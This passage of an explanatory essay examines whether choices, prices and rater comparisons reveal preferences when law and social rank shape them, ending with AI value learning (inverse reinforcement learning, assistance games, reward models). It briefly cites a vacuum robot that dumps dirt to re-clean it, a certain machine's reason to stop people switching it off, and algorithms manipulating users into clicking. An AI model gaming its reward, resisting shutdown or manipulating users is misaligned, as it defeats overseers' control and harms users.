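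### Whether it matters if property is coercive

Much of the argument about Hale concerns his use of the word "coercion". He insisted he meant no criticism by it. He thought people hesitate to call a worker's wage the result of coercion because they approve of the wage, and that they would be less confused if they used the word without moral judgement.

Hale's successors have used his argument more critically than he did. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski says that both progressive scholars in the law and political economy movement, who study how law distributes economic power, and "post-liberal" conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari now rely on it. He says both groups take it as an indictment of capitalism.

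Zwolinski (2026), in *Are Markets Coercive?*, objects that if property is coercive because the state helps owners exclude people, then so is the right to control one's own body. A healthy person who refused to give up a kidney would be coercing the patient who would die without it, which Zwolinski thinks looks absurd.

Hale might have accepted the conclusion, since he already said that a worker who threatens to leave is coercing his employer, and he didn't think this made the worker wrong. But then the word "coercion" no longer separates arrangements worth criticising from the rest. This is the more serious part of Zwolinski's objection, and Hale's insistence that he meant no criticism doesn't answer it. Someone who wants to condemn a labour market has to say what is wrong with its particular kind of coercion.

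Zwolinski also rejects the usual libertarian answer, that voluntary exchange is by definition not coercive. People who hold this view can't use coercion to explain why competition is better than monopoly, since neither would involve any. He proposes admitting that markets are coercive and asking how much the coercion matters morally. It often matters a great deal in a company town, or where workers have only one possible employer, but often matters little in a competitive market with a decent safety net, where people have alternatives, their vital interests are safe and no one has much power over them.

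This is a reasonable way to judge markets, but it doesn't tell us whether prices show what people want. To find that out, we need to ask whether prices would have been different if people had wanted the same things but held different rights. We don't need to know whether those rights are just. The price of water is 0.35 loaves whether Ben earned his nine tenths of the water and bread or bribed the judge to get them.

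Nearly everyone thinks that a healthy person may refuse to donate a kidney, and that the law should protect the refusal. But nobody would conclude from a hospital's list of transplants that the patients who didn't get a kidney didn't want one, because even a justified entitlement can prevent a preference from appearing in the data.

The two questions overlap for individual choices. If a woman in a company town takes the only job there, we learn that she prefers it to leaving town or having no wage. If she takes the same job in a city with ten employers and unemployment benefit, we learn that she prefers it to nine other jobs and to living on the benefit. So the conditions that make Zwolinski less worried about coercion also tend to make her choice better evidence of what she wants.

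They don't do the same for prices. A city could have ten competing employers and a generous safety net while a tenth of its people owned most of its wealth. What the woman earns would still depend on what customers would pay for the things she makes, and the richest tenth would have far more say in that than anyone else. Hale granted that someone could consistently oppose government direction of industry without believing that market demand directs it best, because officials might do worse. That would be a reason to leave prices alone, but it would not make them a measure of how much people want things.

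## The view that law and social rank shape what people want

In the economy of water and bread, Ana's taste for water stayed the same however the court divided the goods. But a change in rights may also change tastes. If Ana had grown up owning a tenth of everything, she might have come to care little for water. Even if an observer measured that preference perfectly, the court's decision would still be one of its causes.

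This view goes further than Hale's argument about prices. If legal limits and budgets have also changed what people want, knowing about them helps an analyst much less.

### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who judges arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants has no reason to object to keeping the fox from the grapes, since the fox doesn't want them. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because it couldn't have them.

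Elster defines adaptation fairly narrowly. It happens without the person noticing, relieves her frustration, and usually works by making the unavailable option seem worse. Someone who deliberately trains herself to enjoy a simple life has also adjusted to her options, but Elster treats her case differently because she chose to change.

A person can also come to prefer what she has by learning what it is like. Suppose two walkers have kept to a lane for ten years because a fence keeps them out of the field, and both now say they prefer the lane. One has learned to recognise the birds in the hedges, while the other has told herself that the field is dull. Elster suggests looking at what happens when the options expand. If the owner opens the gate and both women try the field for a month, the birdwatcher will probably go back to the lane, because she still knows what she likes about it. The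 other may find that she likes the field.

The test is useful but not conclusive. The birdwatcher might find better birds in the field and switch too, which would also be learning. The other walker might be so used to the lane that she never tries the gate. An observer who has only the log from the fenced years can't run the test.

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum write about people who have long been poor or powerless. Sen argues that such people often limit their desires to what seems possible, so measures of satisfaction make their lives look better than they are. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows did, though Sen saw no reason to think the widows were healthier.

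In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a woman who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Men there earned more and could be promoted to easier work. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum would judge Jayamma's situation by what she is able to do and be, not by whether she is content with it.

Jayamma's silence is weaker evidence of an adaptive preference than it may appear. She could have wanted equal pay all along but seen no point in asking for it. In that case, her preferences never changed, and she kept quiet only because of what she believed about her options. To show that she had adapted, we would need some sign that she had stopped wanting the higher wage.

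### Law and markets as causes of taste

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this idea to law in articles such as *Legal Interference with Private Preferences* (1986) and *Preferences and Politics* (1991). He argues that people's preferences may depend on the legal rules already in force, including the rules about who owns what. The state has to assign entitlements somehow, so it can't avoid having some influence on what people want. This is his reply to the many people who think a government should respect the preferences its citizens already have.

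A court deciding whether a factory may pollute would like to know how much the residents want clean air, but this may depend on whether they have ever had a right to it. Hale's railway commission had a similar problem, because the market values it might have consulted depended on its own decision. Sunstein argues that what people want can also depend on the legal decision.

We can't simply ask what people would want if the law had left them alone, because a public right to cross a field is a legal rule, just as the owner's right to fence it is. Someone who thinks a fence has distorted a walker's wants has to explain why her wants under open access would be a better guide.

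Samuel Bowles makes a similar claim about markets in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), which reviews evidence from experiments, anthropology, history and other fields that the way a society organises its economy affects people's tastes, their values and how they see their choices. He counts all of these as preferences "broadly construed". This definition covers more than how people rank options, so some of his evidence could be right without showing that anyone's ranking has changed.

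In *The Devil is in the Details*, an essay on a later book by Bowles, the economist Rachel Kranton (2017) explains why this matters for policy. Economists usually predict the effect of a fine or subsidy by assuming that people's preferences stay the same, but she notes that incentives can erode people's social motives. Suppose people help at a library because they care about it, and the library starts to pay them £2 an hour. If the payment makes them care less, fewer may turn up. An analyst who looked only at how many turned up might wrongly conclude that they had never cared much.

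### Land titles in Buenos Aires

Landowners differ from other people in many ways, and someone who thinks that money matters may work harder to become a landowner. To test whether ownership changes people, a researcher therefore needs a case in which ownership depended on something close to chance. *Property Rights and Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2004) studies such a case in San Francisco Solano, on the outskirts of Buenos Aires.

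In 1981 about 1,800 landless families, organised through the Catholic Church, occupied wasteland there and divided it into small plots. They thought the state owned the land, but it was made up of thirteen tracts with different private owners. In 1984 the provincial congress passed a law to take the land, compensate the owners and transfer the plots to the squatters. Eight owners accepted the compensation, and families on their tracts received titles in 1989–91. The other five went to court. One later settled, which led to more titles in 1997–98, but four cases were still open in 2004.

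Whether a family could get a title therefore depended on whose land it had settled on. In 1981 the families didn't know there were private owners, so they couldn't have chosen plots whose owners would later give up the land. The two groups of families were similar in age, education and parents' education, and their plots were about the same distance from a nearby creek, though the plots without titles were slightly larger.

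In the main area, families on 592 plots had titles. The state had never offered titles for another 410 plots, and the occupants of 80 more missed the offer because they had moved, died or failed to complete the paperwork. Families that missed the offer may be unusual in other ways, so Di Tella and colleagues based their estimates on whether the former owner had given up the land, which the family couldn't control.

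In early 2003, interviewers visited a random sample of households without knowing the purpose of the study or which plots had titles. The main comparison covers 313 households that had arrived before the end of 1985, of which 191 had titles. A polling firm asked 546 residents of greater Buenos Aires the same questions.

| Belief | Squatters without titles | Squatters with titles | Buenos Aires residents |
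|---|---|---|---|
| A person can succeed on his or her own | 32.2% | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| Money is important for happiness | 48.7% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| People who make an effort end up better off | 73.7% | 78.5% | 72.6% |
| One can trust other people | 29.5% | 41.3% | 47.6% |
| Number of these beliefs held, out of four | 1.84 | 2.30 | 2.34 |

After allowing for differences between families and plots, Di Tella and colleagues estimate that a land title raised the share who believed in individual success by 15 percentage points, the share who thought money important by 18 and the share who trusted others by 12. The estimate for trust is the least certain, and they found no effect on beliefs about effort. The combined score was about 25% higher for families with titles based on the averages in the draft, but 20% higher in the article published in 2007, *The Formation of Beliefs*.

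The families had kept the land by acting together, yet those with titles were more likely to say that a person can succeed alone. Di Tella and colleagues think this counts against the idea that people were simply learning from experience. Perhaps families with titles came to hold beliefs that suited their new situation. Like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour, families without titles may also have had more reason to think money unimportant, since that would make their bad luck easier to bear.

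But the study gives little evidence that titles changed what people valued. The interviewers also asked whether a faster bricklayer should earn more than one with a larger family, how far the government should help flood victims at the expense of schools, whether it should reduce the gap between rich and poor, and whether a family may occupy land that its owner isn't using. Di Tella and colleagues regard these answers as closer to preferences than the beliefs in the table, and found no significant difference between the groups on any of the questions.

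The sample is too small to rule out effects on single questions. For the question about occupying unused land, the estimate is 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The four answers together are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 4, titles raised the score for market-friendly values by 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.3, and raised the score for beliefs by 0.46. So any overall effect on these values was probably smaller than the effect on beliefs.

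Even a real effect on beliefs may be easy to undo. *Reality versus propaganda in the formation of beliefs about privatization*, a later study of a privatised water company by the same researchers, found that people who had seen the company's investments first-hand rated water privatisation 0.8 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. Showing people government propaganda against privatisation almost cancelled out this difference.

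### Wanting to rank above other people

Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that people buy some things to show others how rich they are, a practice he called conspicuous consumption. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch wrote about positional goods, whose value to a person depends on how they compare with what others have. A degree, for example, helps a job applicant more if her rivals don't have one.

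The economist Robert Frank developed the idea in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985). When one person moves up in rank, others move down, so people can spend a lot on positional goods without getting ahead. If every applicant for a job buys a suit that costs £300 more, each is £300 poorer and none looks smarter than the rest. The shop would record strong demand for expensive suits, even if every applicant would have preferred that nobody bought one.

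Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, used a 12-question survey to ask 257 staff, faculty members and students at the Harvard School of Public Health directly about relative standing. The survey contrasted having twice as much as other people with having double that amount but less than everyone else. For example, respondents could earn £50,000 while others earned £25,000, or £100,000 while others earned more. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% turned down the higher income.

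People at one school of public health may not be typical. But the blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes a later survey of a random sample in Sweden, in which people cared a good deal about their relative position in income and cars, but not in leisure or car safety. The paper *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that such surveys are misleading and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income.

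The survey answers are also hard to interpret. Someone who earned £100,000 in a world of richer people might lose every house near a good school to a higher bidder. She could therefore choose the lower income because she wants the house, without caring about rank for its own sake. And if she does care about rank, the survey doesn't show whether living in an unequal society made her care.

In *Conspicuous Consumption and Race*, Charles, Hurst and Roussanov (2009) used American survey data from 1986 to 2002 to study spending by 49,363 households headed by people aged 18 to 49. They counted clothing, jewellery, personal care and cars as visible goods. Black households spent about 26% more on these than White households with similar long-run incomes and family circumstances, and Hispanic households spent about 23% more. The difference was roughly $1,900 a year. Black households spent less on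 most other things, including education and health.

One explanation is that the groups have different tastes, but Charles and colleagues regard this as close to a tautology. In their model everyone has the same utility function,

v(y − c) + u(c) + w(s),

where y is a person's income, c is her visible spending, and s is the income that other people infer from her spending and her group. The functions v, u and w give the value she gets from her unseen spending, her visible goods and her status.

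A made-up example shows why the group matters. It ignores any direct enjoyment of jewellery and scores each person by multiplying the money she has left by the income others think she has, both in thousands of pounds. (This gives the same ranking as the formula when v and w are logarithms.) Some people in the group earn £30,000 and the rest earn £40,000. The £30,000 earners buy no jewellery and score 30 × 30 = 900. The £40,000 earners can set themselves apart by spending £7,500 on jewellery, because a £30,000 earner who copied them would score 22.5 × 40 = 900 and gain nothing.

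Now some people who earn £20,000 join the group. Without jewellery they score 20 × 20 = 400. The £30,000 earners have to spend about £6,700 to set themselves apart from the newcomers, which lowers their score to about 700. The £40,000 earners then have to spend £12,500, because a £30,000 earner who copied them would score 17.5 × 40 = 700 and gain nothing. A woman on £40,000 therefore buys £5,000 more jewellery than before, although her income and preferences have not changed.

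The model predicts that people with a given income will spend more on visible goods when their group is poorer. Charles and colleagues tested this by treating people of the same race in the same state as a group. When a group's average income was 1% higher, visible spending at a given household income was about 0.6% lower for White households and about 0.44% lower for Black and Hispanic households taken together. Their total other spending showed no such pattern. Once the researchers adjusted for the group's average income, the racial gaps in visible spending almost disappeared. *Status Inequality* also reports that visible spending falls as the average income of a household's reference group rises.

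People partly choose where to live, so some of this could reflect who moves to which state. Charles and colleagues also accept that tastes may differ somewhat between groups, but their main explanation doesn't depend on this. It supports the claim that rank affects what people buy, but they assume that rank doesn't change people's preferences.

Rank may also affect how people value others. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports on an online game in which about 2 million people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The scenarios tested nine factors, including age, the number of lives and social status. Players in very unequal countries, such as Venezuela and Colombia, were more likely to spare a business executive than a homeless person, according to *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*.

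Growing up in an unequal society may lead people to value executives' lives more, but a correlation across countries can't establish this. Unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways, and the people who chose to play may not be typical of their countries.

The game also limited what players could express. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that its format produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. When they revised the format, most people wanted the car to treat lives equally. According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, Awad's team replied that players still showed a preference for inequality when, after 13 decisions, they could move sliders to show how much each factor mattered to them. But each slider started at the position implied by the player's earlier choices, so anyone who left it alone would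 seem to confirm those choices.

On reflection, people might not endorse some of those choices. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* reports that a German ethics commission recommended in 2017 that self-driving cars not distinguish between people by age, gender or social status.

### Changed tastes or changed circumstances

Stigler and Becker explained apparent changes of taste by prices, incomes and skills. They could accept much of this evidence, because a land title changes a family's circumstances. Galiani and Schargrodsky found in a companion study that families with titles invested more in their houses and their children's education, and *Effects of land titling on the urban poor* (2017) replicated their results. A family that can safely improve its house has more use for money, so the family may be right to think that money matters more for its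 happiness, even if it wants a better house no more than it did before.

The Moral Machine results are harder to explain this way, because players gave up nothing by sparing the executive. But players in different countries may have had different beliefs about the characters. A player might spare an executive because she assumes many employees depend on him, even if she cares no more about him than about the homeless person.

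To show that tastes have changed, a researcher has to put people who have lived under different rules in the same situation and see whether they still choose differently. Carpenter's experiment in *Endogenous Social Preferences* (2005) comes closer. He found that market competition encouraged people to behave opportunistically, which could be an ordinary response to the rules of the game. He also found that the market itself made participants less concerned about others. The second finding is the kind of evidence Sunstein and Bowles need, though a laboratory experiment can't show how a lifetime under one set of property laws affects people.

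There is fairly strong evidence that law and social rank affect people's beliefs and spending, but weaker evidence that they change people's preferences, perhaps partly because preferences are hard to observe. A person's upbringing probably affects her tastes, but none of these studies shows how much entitlements do.

An observer can hope to learn people's tastes by watching them in different circumstances if those tastes are fixed. But if tastes change with the law, a woman may want one thing before a legal change and another afterwards, and the observer can't learn from more data about her choices which preference should count.

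### Who decides that a preference is adaptive

An official who believes that someone's preferences are adaptive may feel free to ignore them. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader argues that development workers often wrongly attribute adaptive preferences to poor women who are making sensible choices among bad options.

Suppose a widow lets her brother-in-law hold the title to her late husband's land. He pays her children's school fees and would stop if she claimed the land. She may want the land very much but want the schooling more. An aid worker might instead think she has learned to believe that women shouldn't own land. If the aid worker registered it in her name without asking her, the children could lose their places at school.

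Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but limits it to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up after thinking about them in better conditions. She denies that people with such preferences have generally lost the ability to judge for themselves, and she wants outsiders to work with them to decide what should change.

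The aid worker could offer to pay the school fees and then ask the widow again about the land. If she now claims it, she probably wanted it all along. If she still refuses, she may have adapted, or she may have another good reason, such as keeping peace in the family. The aid worker would have to talk to her to find out, but could improve her options in the meantime without overruling her.

This works less well when one person's new option is another person's loss. Opening the field to walkers would take away the owner's right to keep them out. He may value solitude so much because the law has always given it to him. Writers on adaptive preferences mostly discuss people who have too little, but people who have a lot can also adapt to what they have. If adjusting to the law were enough to discredit a preference, the owner's objection to a footpath would count for no more than the walker's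 claim to have no interest in one.

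## The view that AI systems can learn values from behaviour

The law may have shaped what the walker and the owner of the field want, but a machine built to help either of them still needs some idea of what that person wants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can't simply write this down. Designers have usually given a machine a fixed objective and left it to find the best way of achieving it. This works in chess, where only the result counts, but elsewhere people leave things out of the objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

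Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty is a safety measure. A capable machine that is sure of its objective has a reason to stop people from interfering, whereas an unsure one has a reason to let a person switch it off, because that person may know that it is about to do something they don't want.

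On this view, a learner with a good enough model of a person, including her mistakes and limits, can infer what she wants from what she does. Whether the inference succeeds depends on what the model includes. The person's choices don't have to be free or wise. Even the walker's log shows that she would rather take the lane than stay at home.

### Inferring a reward function

A reward function gives each outcome a numerical score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the machine learns by trial and error how to get a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way, from behaviour to the reward function. Russell and Andrew Ng introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner observes a person's situation s and her action a at each step, and assumes that she acts to make the expected value of

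r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

as large as possible. Here r is her reward function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The learner looks for a function r that would make her actions the best available.

A machine could copy the behaviour of a walker who goes round a field, but the copy would be useful only while her circumstances stayed the same. It would keep going round after the owner opened the gate, whereas a machine with her reward function could predict whether she would now go in.

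The learner has to find the right reward function, though, and Ng and Russell acknowledged that many fit the same behaviour. A function that scores every outcome as zero fits any behaviour, just as a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might buy any of them. They suggested choosing the function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. For the walker, this could be a bad choice. If the learner treats crossing the field as an option she had, it will pick a function that scores crossing far below taking the lane.

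People also make mistakes, so most later methods assume that they choose well only on average. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use a standard model in which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum covers every option c′ in the choice set. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost never makes a mistake. With β equal to 1, someone choosing between three cafés with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would go to them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

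This model extracts more information from choices than Samuelson's ordinal approach, because how often she picks the worse café also shows how much worse it is. But that extra information depends on the assumption about mistakes. If she goes to the worst café every Friday because a friend works there, the model will treat those visits as errors and underestimate how much she prefers the best one on other days.

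### Teaching, asking and leaking information

In plain inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that adopted the reward function of someone who likes coffee would try to get coffee for itself. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning avoids this flaw by treating the person and the robot as partners in a game. Both receive the person's reward, but at the start only she knows the reward function. The robot therefore does best by learning what she wants, and she does best by helping it learn.

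Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a person can sometimes teach a robot her preferences better by acting differently from how she would act alone. In their example, a person makes two office supplies and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose that a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that began with no idea of her tastes would conclude that she prefers paperclips, probably by a good margin, and make 90 of them. Those would be worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. She should therefore make one of each to show that she values them almost equally, even though this is worth 0.02 less to her than two paperclips.

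Researchers now usually call these "assistance games". *AssistanceZero* (2025) introduced an algorithm that can handle much larger games than earlier algorithms could, and reported that assistants trained with it did better than assistants trained in other ways, in simulation and with real people.

This framework is the most promising answer to the problem of the walker's log, because an assistant that isn't sure why she avoids the field can ask her. But the basic model assumes that she knows her own reward function, and a walker who has adapted to the fence may truthfully say that she has no interest in the field. Russell cites work on people who don't know their own preferences, and he lists several other problems as unsolved, including how to weigh one person's interests against another's, what to do about the positional goods that Veblen and Hirsch described, and how to decide for someone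 whose preferences change. He also worries that a machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

Reward-rational choice, the framework of Jeon and colleagues, applies the exponential formula to almost anything a person does. A researcher has to specify the options the person was choosing from and what each would mean for the robot's behaviour. When someone switches a robot off, for example, her options are to switch it off or leave it alone. Her choice is evidence that she would rather it stopped than carried on.

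People also leave evidence without meaning to. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. The carpet shows no wear, so the robot infers that people have avoided it and that it should too. As with the walker's log, people may have kept off because they wanted the carpet clean or because its owner didn't allow them on it. Keeping off is acceptable in both cases, but if the owner later gave everyone permission, a robot that had mistaken the owner's rule for people's preference could keep steering them around the carpet. Jeon and colleagues warn that a researcher who can't observe the choice set may misjudge it and so infer a worse reward.

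### Learning from pairwise comparisons

A researcher can avoid guessing the choice set by showing people two options and asking which is better. Developers of language models do this by having a model write two answers to the same question. With β set to 1 and only two options, the exponential formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

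Dividing this by the probability of choosing B gives the odds of choosing A, which are exp(r_A − r_B). If people choose A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, so the difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they choose A 90% of the time, the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. Only differences in reward affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every reward leaves them the same. Training adjusts a reward model until its differences match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Developers can then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

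The formula assumes that each option has the same reward regardless of the other options available. Researchers can test this assumption. If it holds, and people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, they will choose A over C 90% of the time, because the odds multiply. The assumption fails for people like Sen's guest, who would accept tea from a host who offered only tea but turn it down from one who also offered cocaine.

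Someone also has to decide what counts as an option. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes between two places, two of which begin with the same road. If drivers choose between whole routes, the exponential formula gives each route a third of the traffic. If they choose one turning at a time, half of them take the shared road, so each of its two routes gets a quarter. An observer who saw a third of drivers on each route would therefore conclude from the first model that the routes were equally good, and from the second that the two routes using the shared road were better than the other one.

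The simplest use of the formula also fits one reward function to everybody. Suppose answer A gives directions by the shortest route, which has steps, and answer B gives directions by a route without steps. If 75 people in 100 always choose A, and the other 25 use wheelchairs and always choose B, the difference in reward is again 1.1, even though none of these people was ever in doubt. A system that always gave the answer with the higher reward would direct the wheelchair users to the route with steps.

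Finally, the formula treats mistakes as random and their frequency as depending only on the difference in reward. A hurried rater and a careful one might both like A better than B by 1.1, but if the hurried rater's β is 1 and the careful rater's is 2, the careful rater will choose A 90% of the time and the hurried one only 75%. A learner that uses a β of 1 for everyone will estimate the careful rater's preference as twice as strong as the hurried rater's. And if an employer has told all the raters to favour polite answers, their choices will depart from their own rankings in the same direction every time, so averaging will not remove the error.

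### What the behaviour records

This approach has been most convincing for driving. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They described each route by its road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns, and fitted a weight to each feature. On 7,403 trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance actually driven, compared with 72% for a model that always chose the fastest route.

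None of these features records who had the right of way. Part of the penalty the model assigns to a left turn, for instance, may come from the law that makes American drivers wait for oncoming traffic. This omission hardly matters for predicting routes, since drivers have to wait whatever the reason, but it matters more for a self-driving car. Suppose the car learns from drivers who stop at the end of a side road, and interprets their stopping as a dislike of being near other cars. On the main road, it may then stop for cars that are supposed to wait for it.

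Researchers still learn from driving because, as *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) explains, a reward function for human driving is tedious to write, while recordings of real traffic easily demonstrate the behaviour. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) applies Ziebart and colleagues' method to ten pairs of drivers. At each recorded moment, a planning program generates the moves it could make, and the one closest to what the driver did over the next three seconds counts as her choice. The fitted model ranked the drivers' choices at 0.898 on average, where 1 is the best and 0.5 is chance. The model predicts well, but the choice set came from the program rather than the driver. If a driver hung back because she thought her companion was entitled to go first, the model would treat this as a preference for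 hanging back.

*DRIVE* (2025) criticises the usual assumption that a single reward can capture all of a driver's preferences, and learns "soft constraints" from demonstrations instead. This is a step towards separating rules from preferences, but the constraints include comfort as well as social norms, so they still mix what a driver likes with what other people expect of her.

Google Maps is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A 2024 paper described a reward function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Road law is mostly public, so a developer can often mark a private road as closed, which prevents the system from treating the lack of traffic there as evidence that drivers dislike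 the road. For other kinds of behaviour, developers rarely have such good information about what people were allowed to do.

Income is the main difficulty in learning values from shopping. Suppose two shoppers with the same tastes choose between a £1 loaf and a £4 loaf, and both would get 2 more units of enjoyment from the £4 loaf. The richer shopper counts each extra pound as a loss of 0.3 units, so the £4 loaf is ahead by 1.1 units and she buys it 75% of the time. The poorer shopper counts each extra pound as a loss of 1 unit, so the £4 loaf is behind by 1 unit and she buys it 27% of the time. An AI system trained on their purchases without their incomes will wrongly infer that the poorer shopper likes cheap bread more.

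Economists put prices into the model for this reason. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what car buyers wanted under the high tax, then simulated their behaviour under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The researchers knew about the legal rule and built it into their model. However, Danish car taxes had barely changed, so there was little past data to check the predictions against.

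Clicks and ratings depend on who can use a platform and what it shows them, and the platform's owner has a legal right to decide both. Suppose a news site fills nine of its ten places with celebrity stories and one with a science story, and a reader likes both kinds equally. She will click on a celebrity story 90% of the time. A learner that ignores what was on the page will infer a difference in reward of 2.2, when the real difference is zero. The site can correct this mistake because it has a record of what it displayed, but it has no clicks from people who couldn't afford a subscription.

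The display may also change what people want. Russell says that social media algorithms typically optimise for clicks or something similar, and that they learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably. If he is right, the later data partly reflect the platform's effect on its users.

Paid raters choose between answers as part of a job, and their employer is usually entitled to stop giving work to those who don't follow its instructions. A rater who finds a blunt answer more useful may choose the polite one because her instructions require it. Her choice shows that she would rather keep the work than mark the answer she likes. That choice may be what the developer needs to train a polite assistant, but it is poor evidence that people value politeness over bluntness.

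Researchers at OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that their method had trained the language model GPT-3 to follow what its raters and the researchers themselves, for the most part, said they preferred, and not human values in general.

It is harder to say how much individual developers rely on raters in 2026. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, says that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that following people's preferences also means following their values. Li takes this claim from a 2024 paper and doesn't say which companies use which data. The brief also says that training can use preferences generated by language models as well as by people. When a model makes the choices, any human entitlements behind them are another step removed.

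### What alignment researchers mean by values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how researchers in this field use the word "values". They started from four influential papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations, dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Five authors coded the papers, with two reading each one and answering a set of questions about it.

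They found that 82% of the papers treated preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles. They used "preferences" to mean something measured from people's decisions, closer to a pattern of choice than to a ranking in someone's mind. They also found that 79% never defined or described values, although 90% treated values as measurable.

The sample probably overstates how dominant preferences are. Three of the four starting papers are about training AI systems with human feedback, so papers that cite them are especially likely to use people's choices as data. The 82% is better evidence about that line of research than about everyone who works on AI and values. It also can't show whether researchers changed their approach in 2025 or 2026.

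Smart and colleagues say that their coders agreed about 85% of the time on average, but the figures in their table range from 51% to 89% for individual questions and average about 70%. Agreement on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles was among the highest, at 85.5%. But most papers fell into one category, so two people who assigned answers at random in the reported proportions would agree about 69% of the time. After adjusting for chance, agreement on this question was only moderate, with a score of 0.47 where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It is fairly safe to conclude that a large majority of these papers relied on preferences, but not that the share was exactly 82%.

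Smart and colleagues report that 91% of the papers didn't identify any particular group whose values an AI system should follow, and that only 29 of the 94 gave the number of people who had rated the answers. The count of 29 is rough, because the coders agreed only 64% of the time about the size of the rater pool. These results are less prominent, but they may matter more to anyone worried about entitlements. If a paper doesn't identify who made the choices, its readers can't find out what those people were free to choose, what they could afford or what their employer had told them to prefer.

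## The view that behaviour is the wrong evidence of values

Some critics think a developer couldn't learn people's values from their choices even if it knew everything about the conditions under which its raters chose. A learner with a perfect model of the behaviour of the walker who crosses the field despite the nesting birds could predict that she will cross again tomorrow, but couldn't tell that she thinks she shouldn't.

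These critics treat considered values as reasons, which a person can state, criticise and revise. On this view, to find out what someone values, we have to ask her why she acts as she does and give her a chance to change her mind. This appeals to anyone worried that choices reflect legal entitlements rather than preferences, because a walker kept out of a field by a fence can still explain why she thinks the public should be allowed in.

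### Why a ranking isn't enough

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the view that people act more or less to satisfy their preferences and that an AI system should try to satisfy those preferences too. It calls this view the preferentist approach, and objects that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values.

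They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates her options by each thing she cares about, weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides. Suppose a more conscientious walker thinks the field is better for saving time and the lane is better for the birds. In spring she gives the birds more weight and takes the lane. A learner that has recorded only that she ranks the lane above the field will still send her by the lane in autumn, when the birds have gone, whereas one that had also recorded her reason would send her across the field.

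A reward function can still describe this walker if the learner treats disturbance to birds as one more feature and fits a weight to it. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people sometimes can't weigh one value against another. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

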